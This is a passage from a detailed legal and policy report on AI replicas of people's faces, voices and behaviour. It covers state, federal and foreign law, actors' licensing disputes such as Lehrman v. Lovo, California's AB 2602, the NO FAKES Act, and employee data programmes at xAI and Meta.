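- California defines a digital replica as a highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual".
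- Illinois covers computer-made representations of a voice, image or likeness in a sound recording or audiovisual work, if a reasonable person would believe they show that individual.

The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, has a similar scope in its 2025 version.

A company could collect thousands of an advice columnist's answers to readers and build a text chatbot that replies with her bluntness, her favourite phrases and her views on divorce. The chatbot has no voice or face, so it falls outside the California and Illinois definitions however well it imitates her. Tennessee's law could apply if the company used her name, but imitating her way of thinking would not be enough on its own. Copyright protects her columns, so she might sue over copies made during training, but it doesn't protect her style or opinions.

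Lawmakers left style out partly for good reasons. Writers learn by imitating other writers, and a legal right over a way of reasoning would be hard to define and easy to abuse. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised replicas of voices and likenesses, but it did not recommend protecting artistic style. The reasons for leaving style out are weaker for a system built from one person's records to stand in for her than for a human imitator or a model that has absorbed a common style.

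### Does the right of publicity fill the gap?

The right of publicity is a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. It is older than the replica statutes and, in some states, more flexible. Two rulings by a federal appeals court applying California law show how broadly it can apply.

*Midler v. Ford* (1988) began when Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial. When she declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. California's statute didn't help Midler, because it covered only the use of a person's actual voice. But the court held that she could sue under common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. It limited the ruling to cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product.

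*White v. Samsung* (1992) concerned a copy that had neither the person's face nor her voice. A humorous Samsung advertisement set in the future showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board, and viewers could tell that it referred to Vanna White, the hostess of the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The court decided that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but that Samsung might still have appropriated her identity, because it did not matter how a company did so. In 1983, a different appeals court had ruled for the talk-show host Johnny Carson against a company that rented out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, although the phrase was only how an announcer introduced him.

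These cases would help the columnist if she is famous enough. If the company advertised a chatbot with her catchphrases and readers recognised her at once, she could argue that it had taken her identity just as Samsung took White's. But when the full appeals court declined to rehear *White*, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that merely reminded the public of them.

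The argument is much weaker for most people. An insurer that puts questions to a model of a customer's decisions isn't showing that customer's identity to anyone, and no audience would recognise a private person's way of writing emails. The right of publicity also restricts a company's commercial use of an identity, so it does little to stop the company collecting the data and building the replica. State laws differ too, and New York's statute for living people lists attributes such as name, picture and voice, which leaves less room for an argument like White's. The statute can still cover voice clones, and in 2025 a federal court allowed two voice actors to sue Lovo under it.

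### Britain, Denmark and China

British law has no general right of publicity. A celebrity can sometimes sue for passing off, which means misleading customers about who made or approved a product. The singer Rihanna won such a case in 2015 against the clothing chain Topshop, which had sold T-shirts with her photograph. An unknown person would have little chance of winning, because customers wouldn't assume that person had endorsed the product.

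The UK government acknowledged in a March 2026 report on copyright and AI that existing copyright and performers' rights are inadequate against digital replicas, and said it would explore options including a new "personality right", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reported that the government planned to consult that summer. The scope of any new right is undecided. The government's report describes replicas as imitations of a voice or likeness, but a House of Lords committee had complained that creators can't challenge imitations of their "distinctive style, voice or persona", as SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* put it. A right that included style and persona might cover the columnist's chatbot.

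Denmark has proposed a narrower rule. On 8 October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance and voice without their consent. The start date in earlier drafts was July 2026, but Stampe now hoped the law would start in the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill protects everyone, and also protects artists against imitations of their performances. It allows satire and social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, as Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported.

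Stampe has some experience of how hard that line is to draw, because somebody turned a photo from her profile into a video that made her appear to speak. She found it invasive even with a satire label, and she expects the courts to decide such cases.

Under the version that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) analysed, protection would last for 50 years after death, and people could use EU rules on illegal content to make platforms remove imitations. That version required consent only for making an imitation available to others, so a company could build a replica and use it privately without breaching this rule, although the GDPR would still apply. Cyprus adopted a similar right in March 2026, which covers "personal physical characteristics" and performances, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

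China's rules apply earlier, when a replica is made. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reported that the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines in September 2026 that bar people from using AI to create or distribute a recognisable digital replica of another person, including a cloned face or voice, without consent. The guidelines build on a 2024 Beijing Internet Court judgment about a voice actor who had recorded audiobooks for a company. The company supplied the recordings to make a text-to-speech product, and the court held that owning the copyright in them did not entitle the company to let others clone her voice.

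Chinese courts have also given personality some protection. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court published a model case about an app whose users could create an "AI companion" with a celebrity's name and pictures and teach it how to talk. The celebrity won, and the court treated his name, image and personality traits as parts of one overall persona. But the app had used his name and face, so the case doesn't establish that personality traits are protected on their own.

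Two newer sets of Chinese rules nearly cover behavioural replicas. One is the draft measures on "digital humans" that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in April 2026. The measures define digital humans as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and may also have a voice, behaviour or a personality, according to Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*. To use sensitive personal information for modelling, builders would need separate consent, meaning consent for that purpose alone. They would also have to delete personal information if the person withdrew consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. The measures were still a draft in August, when the law professor 陈 (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, listed the unauthorised copying of someone's expressions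 and habits among the risks. The measures would probably not cover a chatbot that only writes, because it has no appearance.

The other set, in force since 15 July 2026, does define a service by behaviour. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the rules as covering AI that simulates human personality traits, thought patterns and communication styles to provide ongoing emotional interaction. But the prohibitions listed in 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) mainly protect the people who talk to the AI, for instance from manipulation and emotional dependence. They don't give people a right to refuse to have their personality copied.

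### The four kinds of data compared

In this table, "habits" means patterns in what someone does and chooses. Physical habits such as typing rhythm can count as biometric data in Europe and California.

| Law | Face | Voice | Writing style | Decisions and habits | Consent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Covered; Article 9 if used to identify | Covered; Article 9 if used to identify | Covered; Article 9 if the texts reveal sensitive facts | Covered; Article 9 if they reveal sensitive facts | Usually explicit under Article 9; otherwise another legal ground may do |
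| Illinois BIPA | Scans of face geometry | Voiceprints | Not covered | Not covered | Written release before collection |
| California privacy law | Sensitive if used to identify | Sensitive if used to identify | Message contents are sensitive | Covered as personal information | Mostly none in advance for adults; some rights to opt out |
| US replica statutes | Realistic likeness | Realistic imitation | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Permission for the uses each statute covers |
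| US right of publicity | Covered | Covered in many states, sometimes including imitations | Only if the public recognises the person | Rarely covered | Permission for commercial use |
| Danish bill | Realistic imitation | Realistic imitation | Not covered | Not covered | Consent before sharing |
| Chinese court guidelines | Recognisable replica | Recognisable replica | Unclear | Unclear | Consent before creating or distributing |

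## What do people agree to when they sell or license their likeness?

Most likeness laws forbid copying a person without permission, so they offer little protection to someone who has given it. An actor who sells the right to build an AI replica relies mainly on the contract, which sets the fee, the permitted uses and the end date. Paid performers should be better off than people who click "accept" on an app's terms, because they know they are selling something and can ask how it will be used. Several still found their replicas saying things they would never have agreed to say.

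### Actors in an avatar catalogue

Companies that sell AI presenters hire actors to supply the faces. In *They sold their likeness to AI -- and regretted it*, a report for the news agency AFP, Mahieddine (2025) describes the work as half a day in front of a green screen, reading from a teleprompter and showing different emotions. The work pays up to a few thousand euros, depending on how long the contract runs and how well known the actor is. A customer then picks a face, a language and a tone, and types a script.

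Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, saw his replica on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes playing a surgeon or a gynaecologist. It recommended lemon balm tea for losing weight and ice baths for acne. Lee told AFP that he wouldn't have minded a nice advertisement, but considered these videos a scam. His contract prevented him from getting them removed.

In October 2024, Adam Coy, an actor and director in New York, licensed his face and voice to a company called MCM for one year and received $1,000. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his replica claimed to be from the future and announced coming disasters. The contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so it allowed the videos. Coy had at first expected to become an animated avatar, and he called watching the result "surreal". He also said the pay was decent for little work.

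The British actor and model Connor Yeates signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for 4,600 euros. In 2022 he found out that someone had used his image to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in Burkina Faso in a coup that year. Synthesia told AFP that a few videos had got past its moderators, partly because of a gap in how it enforced its rules on propaganda and exaggerated claims. The company said it has since introduced new procedures. Some other platforms are much less strict, and an AFP journalist got an avatar on one of them to say outrageous things.

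All three men had lost the chance, which working actors normally have, to read a script and turn it down. A contract can restore some of that control, but Coy's did it badly. A list of forbidden uses protects an actor only from uses its writers anticipated, and hardly anyone would anticipate a prophet from the future. A list of permitted uses would have excluded that role automatically.

Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, told AFP that clients she had worked with hadn't fully understood what they were agreeing to. She sensibly warned in particular against broad rights that are perpetual and irrevocable. For Coy and Yeates, though, the range of uses seems to have mattered more than the length of the licence, since both contracts had end dates and a year is long enough to make an embarrassing video.

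Needing money also made it harder to refuse. Yeates was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed. Coy said that if he were more successful, he might have been able to ask himself whether he was crossing a line. Neither man described being forced, and both knew that a company would make an avatar, so their consent was better than a user's click in those respects. But a person who needs money for rent is in a poor position to negotiate limits on what strangers may later type for the avatar to say.

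AFP wrote that scores of people had had similar experiences. These cases show what such contracts can permit, but AFP didn't estimate how many other people have licensed their faces and been content with the result, so its reporting doesn't establish how often the contracts cause problems.

### Recordings sold for another purpose

The actors AFP interviewed had sold a replica, but Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, say they sold ordinary recordings and that the voice-cloning company Lovo turned those recordings into replicas. The federal judge in their lawsuit recounted these claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025) and assumed they were true, as judges must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before anyone has tested the evidence.

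In October 2019, a user named "tomlsg" contacted Sage on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. When she asked what the recordings were for, the buyer replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, which the company would use only internally and "will not require rights of any sort". She asked whether the recordings would be broadcast and got the same answer. She then delivered them for $400. Sage and Lehrman allege that the buyer was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders.

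Lehrman was even more careful. In May 2020 another anonymous account, which Lovo's lawyers later said belonged to an employee, offered him work for "research purposes only". He asked the buyer to guarantee not to use the scripts for anything else and to confirm that nobody would rearrange them. The buyer agreed to both, and Lehrman sent the recordings for $1,200.

According to the complaint, Lovo cloned both actors' voices and offered the clones to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Paying customers got full commercial rights to what they generated. Snow was allegedly the software's default voice, and Lovo used it in its own advertising. Lovo also played Sage's real voice alongside its clone when pitching to investors. The two actors learned of the clones by chance, when they heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice.

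When the actors' lawyer complained in August 2023, Lovo confirmed that it had made the characters from the Fiverr recordings, but said its use was "fully permissioned". It added that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices, which the actors dispute. Oetken wrote in a footnote that Fiverr's terms of service were the only plausible basis for Lovo's right to use the recordings as it did. The actors, however, were relying on what the buyer had told them directly.

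In July 2025 Oetken allowed some of the claims to continue:

- **Contract.** The claims survived. The chat messages described the recordings, the price and the limits on use, which was enough at this stage to show a written agreement. It didn't matter that the buyers had used screen names.
- **New York likeness and consumer law.** Claims under the state's right-of-publicity statute and its consumer protection law also survived.
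- **Copyright.** Most of this part failed. One federal copyright claim survived, and the actors could rewrite another, according to Pollock Cohen's *Voice Actors Can Pursue Some Claims Over AI Voiceovers, US Court Says* (2025), a summary by the actors' own law firm.
- **Trademark.** These claims failed, although Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark and that its owner needn't be a celebrity.

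The ruling establishes only that a court could find that Lovo broke a promise. It is still useful to performers because, under it, a question typed into a chat window could limit what the buyer may do, even without a formal contract. The two actors' questions didn't prevent the cloning, though, and they might never have discovered it without the podcast.

A Scottish dispute over a voice on trains ended without a public ruling on the contract. The voice artist Gayanne Potter made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech-technology company. The technology site Evotek reported that she believed they were for accessibility and e-learning software. In 2025 ScotRail, which runs most of Scotland's trains, introduced an artificial announcer called Iona. BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'* reported Potter's complaint that ReadSpeaker had trained Iona on her voice without her knowledge. ReadSpeaker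 said it had already addressed her concerns "several times". ScotRail said the dispute was between Potter and ReadSpeaker, and that it would not remove the voice.

Potter then got much of what she wanted through politics. *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* (BBC News) reports that people raised the matter with ministers and in the Scottish parliament, and that the government's transport agency announced ScotRail was working on an alternative. By December 2025 the trains had a new AI voice based on a ScotRail employee, Vannessa Sloan, according to *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025). The change doesn't show whether Potter's contract had allowed Iona. Most voice artists would not have this remedy, because few replicas are used on a public railway, where politicians have some influence over the buyer of the voice.

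### Khaby Lame's "behavioral models"

The largest reported sale of a replica involved Khaby Lame, the most followed creator on TikTok. In January 2026 Rich Sparkle Holdings, a Hong Kong company listed in the United States, announced that it had bought his company, Step Distinctive. In its press release, LianaPress' *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame's Core Company* (2026), the company said that Lame had authorised the use of his "Face ID, Voice ID, and behavioral models" to develop an AI twin. The twin would sell products in several languages and host livestreams at any hour. A Chinese livestream company would have the exclusive right to run his commercial work worldwide for 36 months.

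Angelo (2026), in *Getting deported by Trump can't stop top influencer Khaby Lame from notching*, cited a company filing that listed the price as $975 million, all in shares. Lame was also supposed to become a controlling shareholder. This would have given him, at least formally, far more say over his replica than Coy or Yeates had, although another company would have operated it.

The agreement's mention of behaviour is notable because Lame rarely speaks. Audiences know him for a deadpan look and a hand gesture, so a model of how he moves and reacts might be worth more than a clone of his voice. Most likeness laws would give him little protection if a company copied his comic timing but used somebody else's face. A contract can cover anything the two sides name, including habits that no statute mentions.

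However, it has to name them clearly. "Behavioral models" could mean his gestures on camera, or it could mean how he chooses products, answers viewers or reacts to an insult. These would require different records and create different risks. The press release doesn't define the term or say what would happen to the models after the 36 months. A seller would want both in writing, because a model of someone's reactions might be useful long after the last livestream.

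The deal may never have gone through. TheWrap's *TikTok's Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* reported in April that no filing confirmed the press release's claim that the purchase was complete. According to a 31 March filing with the US securities regulator, the purchase was not complete and still depended on an investigation of the business and the stock exchange's approval. Under an earlier filing, the agreement would be void if its conditions were not met or waived by 28 February, according to Inc. Arabia's *Why the World's Biggest TikTok Star's US$975 Million Business Deal Is Suddenly Falling Apart*. Rich Sparkle's shares fell from about $150 to $8.52, and several large brokers restricted trading in them. No filing showed that Lame's company had received the 75 million shares it was due.

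One investment manager told TheWrap he thought the deal was a scam, and a media executive compared it to a "pump-and-dump", in which promoters talk up a cheap stock and then sell. She doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. Neither Lame nor Rich Sparkle answered TheWrap's questions. Either way, the $975 million is very weak evidence of what a behavioural replica is worth.

Edward Klaris, a lawyer who handles such deals, pointed out that payment in shares guaranteed Lame nothing, and advised creators to ask for guaranteed minimum payments. He also said that creators' representatives are sometimes not experts in the deals they make. This is a problem for the American laws on replica contracts, which treat representation by a lawyer as a reason to enforce a vague clause.

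### When a vague clause fails

California's law on these contracts, known by its bill number, AB 2602, is now California Labor Code section 927. It applies to agreements for personal or professional services, such as acting or narration. A clause about a digital replica is unenforceable if all of the following are true:

1. It allows the company to create and use a replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
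2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The person had neither a lawyer nor a union acting for them in the way the law requires.

Under the law, a lawyer counts as representation only if they negotiated the replica rights and the commercial terms are clear, conspicuous, and signed or initialled by the performer. A union counts only if its collective agreement expressly deals with digital replicas. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, a vague clause can still be enforced if the actual uses are consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original recording.

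Davis Wright Tremaine's *State laws regulating AI in entertainment industry* (2025) quotes an example from the bill's author of wording that should fail, which begins "Player consents to the use of Player's name, voice (actual or simulated)". Suppose a company hires a voice actor to narrate safety films and wants to use a replica of her voice for later ones. A clause in the same style as that example might read: "The performer consents to the use of her voice, actual or simulated, in any medium and for any purpose." A specific one might read: "The company may use a replica of the performer's voice to narrate up to twelve safety films for its own staff, in English and Spanish, until the end of 2027."

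| | "Any medium and for any purpose" | "Up to twelve safety films" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the replica replace work she would have done in person? | Yes, if she would otherwise have narrated the later films | Yes |
| Does the clause describe the uses? | No | Yes |
| Result if nobody represented her | Fails, unless the exception applies | Stands |
| Result if a lawyer negotiated it and she initialled clear terms | Stands | Stands |

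Even under the vague clause, the exception would probably let the company use the replica to correct a mispronounced word in a film she had already narrated, but it is very unlikely to cover an advertisement for slimming tea.

The rule is harder to defend when the performer has a lawyer. The law treats the contract as an informed bargain, but a lawyer can't predict the uses under "any purpose" either. The rule is a reasonable way to stop companies from exploiting people who can't bargain, but a description of the uses would do more than a lawyer to ensure that people know how their replica will be used.

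A clause can be specific and still be bad for the person who signs it, because the law doesn't require a fair price, a time limit or a right to see scripts. "Advertisements for health products on social media, worldwide" might well count as reasonably specific, and it would cover the tea that Simon Lee's replica was promoting. When Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about the law in March 2025, nobody had clarified how much detail it requires.

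The law fits film sets much better than avatar catalogues, where actors may have trouble showing that a replica replaced their own work. A studio that uses a replica for an extra scene clearly replaces a day of that actor's work. But the tea seller might never have hired Lee, and could argue that his replica didn't replace anything he would have done. Lee could reply that somebody would have had to appear on camera. The law also covers only voice and likeness, so it wouldn't cover a clause about "behavioral models" unless the models reproduced how the person looked or sounded.

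New York and Illinois have adopted much the same test. However, California's law covers new performances by a replica from 1 January 2025, even under an older contract, while New York's covers only contracts made or changed on or after that date. Coy signed in October 2024, about three months too early for New York's rule to apply.

If a clause is unenforceable, the rest of the contract remains in force. The company loses its contractual permission for the replica, but the performer may still have to sue under another law, such as the right of publicity, to stop the videos or get paid.

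The Joint Policy Committee, which negotiates with performers' unions for the advertising industry, notes in its *California Artificial Intelligence AI Performer Bills Summary* (2024) that the "reasonably specific" test mirrors the 2023 film and television contract negotiated by SAG-AFTRA, the main American actors' union. The film studios' association first opposed the bill because it feared the bill would affect common editing techniques, then became neutral after legislators amended it.

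### Models and union members

Unlike most actors, models often give their agencies a power of attorney to sign contracts for them, so an agency could agree to a replica that the model had never heard of. New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, requires the model's own written consent before an agency or a client creates or uses a digital replica of them. The consent has to set out the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration. To create or alter a replica with AI, an agency needs consent that is separate from its general contract with the model. Routine retouching and colour correction don't count as making a replica.

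This rule is stronger than AB 2602 because it requires the pay and the end date to be in writing, and it doesn't excuse a missing description when the model had a lawyer. A model can still agree to a broad purpose for a low fee, but she will have seen both before the work starts. The act protects only models. If it had covered Coy, his contract would have had to list purposes as well as exclusions.

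SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract requires clear and conspicuous consent, with a reasonably specific description of how the producer intends to use the replica. The consent must be signed separately or set out in a distinct part of the employment contract, so an actor can't give it by accepting a standard form. If the replica appears in the production the actor was hired for, the producer generally pays for the days the actor would have worked. To use the replica in a different production, the producer must get consent and bargain over pay for that use. Producers don't need consent for editing that leaves a performance substantially as the actor gave it, an exception similar to the one in AB 2602.

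The union's 2025 video game agreement, which ended a strike of almost a year, lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so employers can't generate new material with their replicas. Individual contracts rarely include this right.

Tying the replica to a production makes its uses much easier to foresee, because an actor who has read the script has a fair idea of what the replica will say. Paying the actor for the days of work the replica saves also removes part of the producer's reason to use one. But the union's contracts bind only the employers who sign them, and an anonymous buyer on Fiverr had not signed one. Critics of the 2023 deal also objected that a producer could hire somebody else if an actor refused to be copied. That risk is small for a star, but an actor with two lines may feel that they have no real choice.

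### The NO FAKES Act

Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone in the United States a property right in their voice and visual likeness, and a way to make online services take down unauthorised replicas. Legislators from both parties reintroduced it on 20 May 2026, the fourth version in about three years, according to *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) by the law firm CMS. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. At the end of June, it still needed votes in the full Senate and the House.

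Under the bill, an individual would owe $5,000 and a company $25,000 for each work that contains an unauthorised replica. Online services could owe up to $750,000. These sums wouldn't directly help somebody like Simon Lee, because he had authorised his replica. The limits on licences are more important for people who sell their likeness.

In the 2025 version, an adult's licence had to be in writing, be signed and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and it could last no more than ten years. A minor's licence could last no more than five years and ended when the minor turned 18. These limits didn't apply to licences governed by a collective agreement that dealt with digital replicas. The main changes CMS reports for 2026 concern takedowns and exemptions for nonprofit libraries and universities, not licences.

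A ten-year limit would end the perpetual licences that Malchiodi warned about. It would not have helped Coy or Yeates, whose contracts ran for one year and three years. The requirement to describe the uses might have helped them, at least if courts rejected descriptions as broad as "marketing videos".

Supporters argue that a person's protection shouldn't depend on where they live. State laws differ widely, and some do little for people who aren't famous. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, said that "America needs one set of rules for AI". The takedown procedure would also give people a quicker remedy than a lawsuit, since they could ask the platform to remove a video without first finding out who made it.

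The main objection is that the bill would suppress lawful speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two digital rights groups, joined other free-speech groups in urging the committee not to advance it in its current form. Three Republican senators, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, also raised concerns. Cruz cited AI-generated campaign videos that showed Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Luke Skywalker. He called them "hysterical" and said the law should protect videos like these.

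Pratt could at least consent to a replica of himself. Videos that mock somebody who would never agree, such as a political opponent, are harder cases. The bill contains exceptions for protected speech, but a platform that faces large penalties has good reason to remove a video before considering whether it is satire. The 2026 version tries to correct this by letting the person who posted the video dispute the removal with a counter-notice. The platform must then restore the video within 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. That would be adequate for most videos, but 14 days is a long time in the last month of an election campaign.

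## Can an employee refuse to be copied?

An employee who refuses to be copied may lose the job they already have, while an actor who turns down a replica contract loses one offer of work. The employer also usually has the employee's emails, documents and recorded meetings on its own systems, so it could often build a replica without asking the employee for anything.

### What an employee's "yes" is worth

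Recital 43 of the GDPR, an explanatory note that precedes its articles, warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between a person and the data controller. The recital gives a public authority as an example, and the EDPB's consent guidelines apply the same reasoning to employers. Because staff can rarely refuse without fearing the consequences, the guidelines rule out consent as the legal ground for most uses of data at work.

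The exceptions are requests that staff can refuse without any negative consequences. In the guidelines' example, a film crew will be filming in one part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the film. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building until the crew leaves.

An employee's consent is suspect but can be valid. Greece's regulator fined a company that had relied on its employees' consent, as Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent* explains. But Belgium's regulator accepted that an employee had consented freely despite the imbalance of power with the employer, according to AKD's *Litigation Chamber rules on validity of employee consent under GDPR*. IAPP's *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment* advises that employees should be confident that refusing won't harm their current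 or future employment. A company that was also deciding whom to lay off would find it hard to give employees that confidence about refusing a replica.

An employer that can't rely on consent may still have another legal ground. Blake Morgan lists several, including performance of the employment contract and the smooth operation of the business. Employees can object to some of these uses, but the employer doesn't need them to agree. The rule against pressured consent can therefore mean that employees aren't asked at all.

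Employees do have other protection, since the employer must show that it needs the data. A whole mailbox or other message archive would also contain sensitive facts, for which the employer would normally need explicit consent, and regulators distrust consent given at work. An employer in Europe would therefore find it very hard to justify legally copying everything a named employee has written, and this probably protects staff better than a consent form would.

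American employees have much less legal protection. In nearly every state, an employer can fire someone for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the law usually doesn't protect someone who refuses to let the company record them. Employers can generally monitor work computers, though New York requires them to give written notice. Even BIPA, the strict Illinois law on face scans and voiceprints, lets employers require a signed release as a condition of employment.

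In the US, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who organise or protest together to improve their working conditions. The agency that enforces it has stated that employers may not use AI to interfere with organising, including through surveillance, according to HRD's *Meta workers are posting flyers in bathroom stalls*. However, the right to sign a petition against monitoring does not let employees switch the monitoring off.

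### Project Skippy

In April 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked some of its staff to record their faces and voices. Most were "AI tutors", who improve the company's chatbot, Grok, by doing tasks such as rating its answers. More than 200 employees recorded their faces for the plan, code-named Project Skippy.

At a staff meeting, an xAI lawyer said the company was developing avatars for users to talk to and needed the recordings to teach the avatars to behave like people. The company reportedly assured staff that it would not make digital versions of them. But the form it had asked them to sign gave it a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free" licence over their likeness, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation.

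The assurance described xAI's plans, but the licence determined what it was allowed to do. The quoted words contain no promise against digital versions. The Hans India's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Backlash Over Biometric Data Use for Flirtatious Chatbot* reports that one worker asked whether xAI could later sell their likeness. Under a sub-licensable licence, xAI could at least charge another company for using the likeness. If xAI meant its assurance, it could have added a sentence to the form saying so.

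Another employee asked for a clear, on-the-record statement on whether staff could opt out. The project leader replied that anyone with concerns could contact the people "listed on the second slide", according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. A week later the tutors learned from a note about their role in the company's mission that they would take part in recording audio or video, and that providing such data was "a job requirement". The reports don't describe xAI punishing anyone who still refused, but after that note tutors had good reason to expect punishment.

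In July xAI launched Ani, an anime-style companion that users can dress in lingerie and prompt for explicit sexual comments. Some of the employees who had supplied recordings disliked how sexual the character was. The lawyer had accurately described avatars that users could talk to, but that description would have given the employees little idea of what Ani would be like.

Ani is an animated character who doesn't speak as any one of these employees, so she isn't a replica of any of them, and xAI may have kept its assurance. But the staff lost the chance to decide whether their expressions and voices should help build a sexual companion, and they had also signed away control over later uses. When reporters asked for comment, a spokesperson answered, "Legacy Media Lies," without disputing any particular fact. The Journal had seen company documents.

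The following year, xAI offered employees $420 for their tax returns, to improve Grok's tax advice before the April deadline. Offering to pay for data that employees can keep to themselves is fairer than requiring it as part of the job. But two months later xAI still hadn't paid, Bloomberg reported in *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026).

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

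Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which the company announced to staff in April 2026, recorded how US employees used their computers. Its aim was to train general AI agents to use computers, not to copy any particular person. Meta explained that its models were good at coding but still lacked basic skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

MCI logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally captured screen content. It ran only on a list of approved apps and websites, and the memo told employees they could help "by just doing their daily work", according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers*. But the list covered hundreds of websites, including Slack, LinkedIn and GitHub, according to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*.

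Meta employees asked questions on internal forums, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* published some of the answers. When asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Gmail was on the approved list, so he suggested that worried staff might avoid checking personal email at work. The project had passed "the usual kind" of privacy review. That week, Meta also confirmed that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce.

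Meta left its European staff out of the programme. Platformer attributes this to European privacy law and worker protections, and joked that moving to Europe was the only way to opt out. European law doesn't ban such monitoring outright, but Meta would have had to justify every part of it. Meta would have struggled to show that it needed these particular people's keystrokes, because it could have paid volunteers to produce similar data. In leaked audio of a company meeting, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta used staff instead because models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and its employees were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire.

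Meta employees responded with flyers and a petition, both of which cited the National Labor Relations Act, and a group of British employees began a union drive, according to News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026). The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that Meta then let employees pause the tracking for "up to 30 minutes at a time" or apply for an exemption.

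The pauses helped someone booking a medical appointment. But employees had to think of pausing before anything private appeared, and they can't predict when a colleague will send a message about a divorce. An exemption would have solved this, but having to apply for one meant that employees didn't yet have a right to refuse, and Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request.

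A security failure stopped the programme. On 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone inside the company could access data from employees' laptops. The warning covered 45,000 database tables, which included private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta had found the flaw four days earlier and dealt with it within hours, but the fix failed, according to a later WIRED story quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

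Meta suspended MCI that day. The company said it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed any data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Bosworth conceded that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review. The petition had warned of this kind of exposure. Even an employee who had willingly agreed to the tracking in April would have relied on safeguards that didn't work as described.

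By September more than 1,800 employees had signed, and the programme was still suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned, a choice that the people recorded in April and May did not have. The company had not explained how it had used the data it already held, or whether it had trained any models on them.

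An agent trained on the work logs of thousands of employees is not a replica of any of them, but it raises some of the same consent problems. Someone could use the same logs to model how one named employee works, and an employee who can't refuse the logging has no chance to refuse the replica. The general agent may also take over part of that employee's work, so they could suffer the harm they fear from a replica even if no one builds one.

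Companies may also use such data for more than its stated purpose, as a lawsuit against Meta alleges. When it launched MCI, Meta promised to use the data only for training models and not in performance reviews. In July, 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had used keystroke and activity data, among other things, to choose people for the layoffs. They argue that such measures penalise anyone who has been on medical or parental leave, Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*. The complaint also names "second brain" agents that employees had themselves trained, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*.

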